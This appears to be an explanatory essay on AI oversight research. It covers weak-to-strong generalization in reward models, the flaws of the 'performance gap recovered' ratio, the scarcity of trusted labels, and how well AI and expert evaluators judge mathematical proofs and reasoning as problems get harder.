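As AI systems take on harder work, people will make more mistakes in judging it. One proposal is to train a capable model on imperfect labels and hope that it learns the intended standard without copying the errors. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, and they study it by letting a small model play the part of the imperfect human. Le and colleagues used reward models to test whether the result holds up when the data change. Their procedure has four steps:

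1. Train a small reward model, the teacher, on half of a preference dataset, using the dataset's own labels.
2. Have the teacher label the other half. For each pair it gives a probability q that the first response is better.
3. Train a larger reward model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
4. Test both models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from other datasets.

The student's own probability p comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, and training minimizes

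L = −(1/N) Σ [ qᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − qᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

If the teacher is 70% sure that the first response is better, the loss on that pair is lowest when the student is also 70% sure. Copying the teacher exactly would therefore give the lowest possible loss on the training pairs. A student can do better than its teacher only if it learns the general pattern in the labels more easily than it learns the teacher's individual mistakes.

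The study used one pair of Llama models and one pair of Qwen models, with teachers of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. Of the six datasets, three cover helpfulness and three cover harmlessness. Each dataset served in turn as the source, with the other two in its category as targets, for a total of 12 training setups and 24 transfers across the two model pairs. Le and colleagues also trained a "ceiling" for each setup, a model of the student's size that learned from the dataset's own labels.

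They define three measures, all in percentage points of accuracy:

source gain = student on source − teacher on source

target gain = student on target − teacher on target

net transfer = target gain − max(0, teacher on source − student on source)

Net transfer penalizes a student that improves on the target but gets worse than its teacher on the source. In SEAM, an existing method, the large model writes out reasons, which the small model uses to choose a label. With the Llama models and the helpfulness dataset HelpSteer3 as the source, SEAM gained 9.95 points on the target, another helpfulness dataset called Anthropic Helpful, but lost 15.67 points on HelpSteer3, for a net transfer of −5.72.

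Some results for plain training, with no additions to the procedure above, were:

| Models | Source → target | Source gain | Teacher on target | Student on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | +1.7 | 64.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful → UltraFeedback | +0.5 | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama | HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | +1.7 | 53.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama | Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | +3.1 | 88.5% | 88.5% |
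| Qwen | HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | −3.1 | 59.4% | 59.4% |

Le and colleagues emphasize that a student can do well on the source and then fail to transfer, as the Llama student did from Anthropic Harmless to RAIL, but their full results are more encouraging. With plain training, the student beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 transfers. The average gain was 2.4 points on the target, twice the 1.2 points on the source. Many of the individual gains are small, though, and accuracy varied by up to about 0.8 points between training runs.

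A student can also beat a poor teacher and still be inaccurate. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 was right on 75.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs but only 54.4% of Anthropic Helpful pairs. Its target gain was still positive because its teacher was barely better than chance. Someone deciding whether to rely on the student needs to know its accuracy on the target as well as its gain.

On the target datasets, students with plain training were on average 6.4 points less accurate than a large model trained on the target's own labels. Training the students on the source's own labels instead of the teacher's would have closed only 1.2 points of that gap. The other 5.2 points came from training on the source dataset rather than the target.

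In these experiments, the teacher labeled data similar to its own training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) studied teachers that had to label unfamiliar data. Their students rarely used their greater ability as fully as they did without the shift. Real oversight could involve people labeling work they don't fully understand and the student then judging work that differs from what they labeled.

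### Why the usual ratio misleads

Studies of weak-to-strong generalization often report the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A value of 0% means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 100% means that it matches the ceiling. The ratio is easy to read when the ceiling is well above the teacher. In one of Le and colleagues' setups, with the Qwen models and the harmlessness dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the teacher scored 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05%. A student trained with an extra term that rewards confident predictions scored 89.20%, so

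PGR = 1.23 / 0.08 = 1,537.5%

The test set has 1,222 pairs, so the denominator of 0.08 points corresponds to a single pair. With the same student accuracy, the ratio would have been 212% if the ceiling had scored half a point higher and −293% if it had scored half a point lower. Half a point is well within the variation between training runs. On Anthropic Harmless, the same student was 0.39 points less accurate than its teacher.

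Reporting the difference in points avoids this problem. With the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, Le and colleagues' method gained 3.57 points over the teacher, but its PGR was only 67%. That gain is nearly three times the 1.23-point gain above.

### A remedy and where it failed

Le and colleagues' remedy, ANCHOR, assumes that a large pretrained model already represents many features useful for judging responses, and that training on one dataset's weak labels can overwrite them. It adds a penalty to the loss:

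L + λD

D is the average squared difference between the student's internal representation of a response and the representation from a frozen copy of the student made before training. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

ANCHOR raised the average source gain from 1.2 to 2.3 points and the average target gain from 2.4 to about 3.4. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful. ANCHOR also made Llama reward models an average of 2.2 points better than plain training did at picking the best of four answers. In the one run where Le and colleagues measured training time, ANCHOR increased it by about 14%.

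In at least five of the 24 transfers, students trained with ANCHOR had lower target accuracy than students with plain training. The clearest failure was the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3. It beat its teacher slightly on HelpSteer3 but scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, where the teacher scored 59.4%. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this. The ceiling model, which learned from HelpSteer3's own labels, also did worse than the small teacher on Anthropic Helpful, at 58.4%. The two datasets may reflect different preferences, in which case learning HelpSteer3's more thoroughly would not help on Anthropic Helpful.

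A simpler penalty that keeps the model's weights near their starting values did better than ANCHOR on one target and worse on another. Preserving what the model had already learned seems to help, but the best method depends on the target, and a developer needs labels from the target to identify it.

### When nobody can supply the labels

Le and colleagues could spot the failed transfers because all of their target datasets had labels. But trusted labels are scarcest for work that people can't judge well, which is where they are most needed for oversight. If the people labeling new data overlook the same flaw as the evaluator, their labels will confirm its mistake instead of correcting it.

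*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this concern to AI systems that do safety research, where many tasks have no clear test of success. It recommends choosing and training human judges more carefully and giving them better tools, but says this is unlikely to be enough. Other proposals break a hard task into parts people can check, or have AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The paper says it is unclear whether either approach works for safety research.

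Researchers run short of trusted labels even on ordinary tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against relying on AI judges but used one to label most of its code-quality benchmark. People had scored 15 of the 54 items, and the researchers tuned a model until its scores came within 0.3 of the human ones on average, then used it to score the other 39. They disclose this and explain that they would otherwise have had no benchmark. For those 39 items, agreement with the benchmark means agreement with another learned evaluator. The paper's contract-review data had only human labels, but a bug in the loading software reversed some of the decisions.

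For many tasks, people can produce the labels with enough effort. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises researchers who scan records of AI behavior to use a program or one careful person to label objective features, such as whether a tool call succeeded. It recommends several raters for subjective features, such as harmfulness, and domain experts for specialized topics. Labeling is harder when the experts disagree or can't tell.

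### Hidden answer keys

Researchers can test evaluators on questions with known answers. The evaluator judges a solution without seeing the answer key, and the researchers then check its judgment against the key. This can imitate cases where an overseer has to judge work beyond its own ability.

Such questions are expensive to write and have to stay secret. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes several collections. FrontierMath has a few hundred unpublished problems, and outsiders must pay for access to the programs that check answers to its set of open problems. First Proof has ten questions from its creators' unpublished research and relies on people to grade the answers. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data but makes the results harder for others to reproduce.

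A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and this limits answer keys more on harder problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the first error in solutions written by language models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error in grade-school problems, 18.8% in the competition dataset MATH and 51.8% in the Olympiad-level Omni-MATH. An evaluator that agreed perfectly with the answer key would therefore have approved more flawed solutions than sound ones on Omni-MATH.

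In formal logic, a computer can certify the labels, so people don't have to supply them. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested evaluators that check whether a model has translated an ordinary statement into logic correctly. One standard reward model had an AUC of 0.76 on data like its training data, but only 0.51 to 0.58 on six unfamiliar styles of problem. A second, which scores individual steps, fell to 0.56 to 0.63 on three of the styles but improved slightly on the other three. The paper's own evaluator, a language model asked for a verdict, kept an AUC above 0.82 on five styles but dropped from 0.96 to 0.64 on the sixth.

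These results show that a careful test is possible without human labels. But the errors in the unfamiliar test sets were artificial changes to correct translations, and real mistakes may look different. Also, a computer can't certify most work that needs oversight the way it can check a formula. For example, it can't certify that a research plan is wise or that an agent has told its user everything important.

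### Expert labels

Experts can judge reasoning that an answer key doesn't cover, but their labels become less dependable as the problems get harder. For ProcessBench, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who hesitated so often that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts first judged each solution, and up to two more judged it if they disagreed. The first three agreed on 66.7% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems, but on only 47.8% of flawed solutions to the harder Omni-MATH problems. The benchmark leaves out the roughly 30% of all solutions on which no three experts agreed. Those were probably among the hardest to judge, so an evaluator's score on ProcessBench may be higher than its accuracy on everything the models wrote.

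Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, extended this approach to university-level proofs. Experts with PhD-level training labeled 888 proofs by language models, separating fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Some leading models of mid-2026 then judged the same proofs:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 27% |
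| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% |

These figures cover only difficult proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept those on which a screening model gave inconsistent verdicts. Judges also sometimes correctly rejected a proof without finding its error. When the judge's explanation also had to match the experts', the share of invalid proofs handled correctly fell by an average of 12 points.

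On 31 mathematics problems that the models both solved and judged, the better solvers were also better at rejecting invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between solving ability and overall judging ability was only 0.21, partly because GPT-5.5, the best solver, rejected many valid proofs over minor details.

Training on expert labels improved performance substantially. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and about 1,200 repaired proofs that other models had checked. On 94 proofs left out of training, it scored 82.1 on a measure that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. They ran the judge eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if it passed every time. Without that step, the lead was smaller, with a score of 79.1.

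The result is good evidence for using expert labels where experts exist, but the sample is small. It also covers new proofs, though not necessarily new problems. This matters because Singh and colleagues' judges mostly did worse on new questions.

### From easy cases to hard ones

The most ambitious approach is to train an evaluator on problems that people can judge and rely on it to judge problems they can't. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) proposed this as a way to supervise systems more capable than people. It trained a reward model on the easier problems in the MATH dataset, levels 1 to 3, and used it to score solutions to levels 4 and 5. The reward model helped another model solve the harder problems, both by choosing among its answers and by providing a reward in training. The method assumes that human labels on the easy problems are generally good, and such labels are much easier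 to get for easy problems than for hard ones. But people can still solve the level 4 and 5 problems, which come from the same dataset as the easier ones.

ProcessBench tested a larger shift between training and test data. Most of its trained evaluators had learned from grade-school math problems and the MATH dataset. The scores below combine accuracy on flawed solutions, where the evaluator must find the first error, with accuracy on correct ones.

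| Evaluator | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Trained on human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Every evaluator did worse on harder problems, so some of the decline comes from the problems themselves. Skywork lost 50 points, far more than the others. One possible reason is that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues chose its pass mark to give the best score on the grade-school problems. The source of the training labels may also matter. Several of the weaker evaluators learned from automatic labels, which count a step as good if it tends to lead to the right final answer. These labels are unreliable on hard problems, where flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer. The evaluator trained on human labels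 for each step lost 24 points, about half as many as Skywork.

These models are now old, and o1-mini, which can reason at length, already kept most of its accuracy on Olympiad problems. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found the same general pattern on a related question. It sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and trained language models to answer them. Training helped less the further the test questions were from the training questions in difficulty, whether harder or easier. The study tested how well models answer questions, not how well they judge answers, but it suggests that success over a small jump in difficulty is weak evidence of success over a large one.

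After training an evaluator on easy problems, a developer can measure how its performance changes on steadily harder ones, for as long as experts still agree on the labels. A slow decline like o1-mini's gives some reason to trust the evaluator on problems slightly harder than those, and a steep one like Skywork's is a reason not to. On much harder problems, the developer is extrapolating, and the errors on work nobody can check may not resemble the errors that experts could catch.
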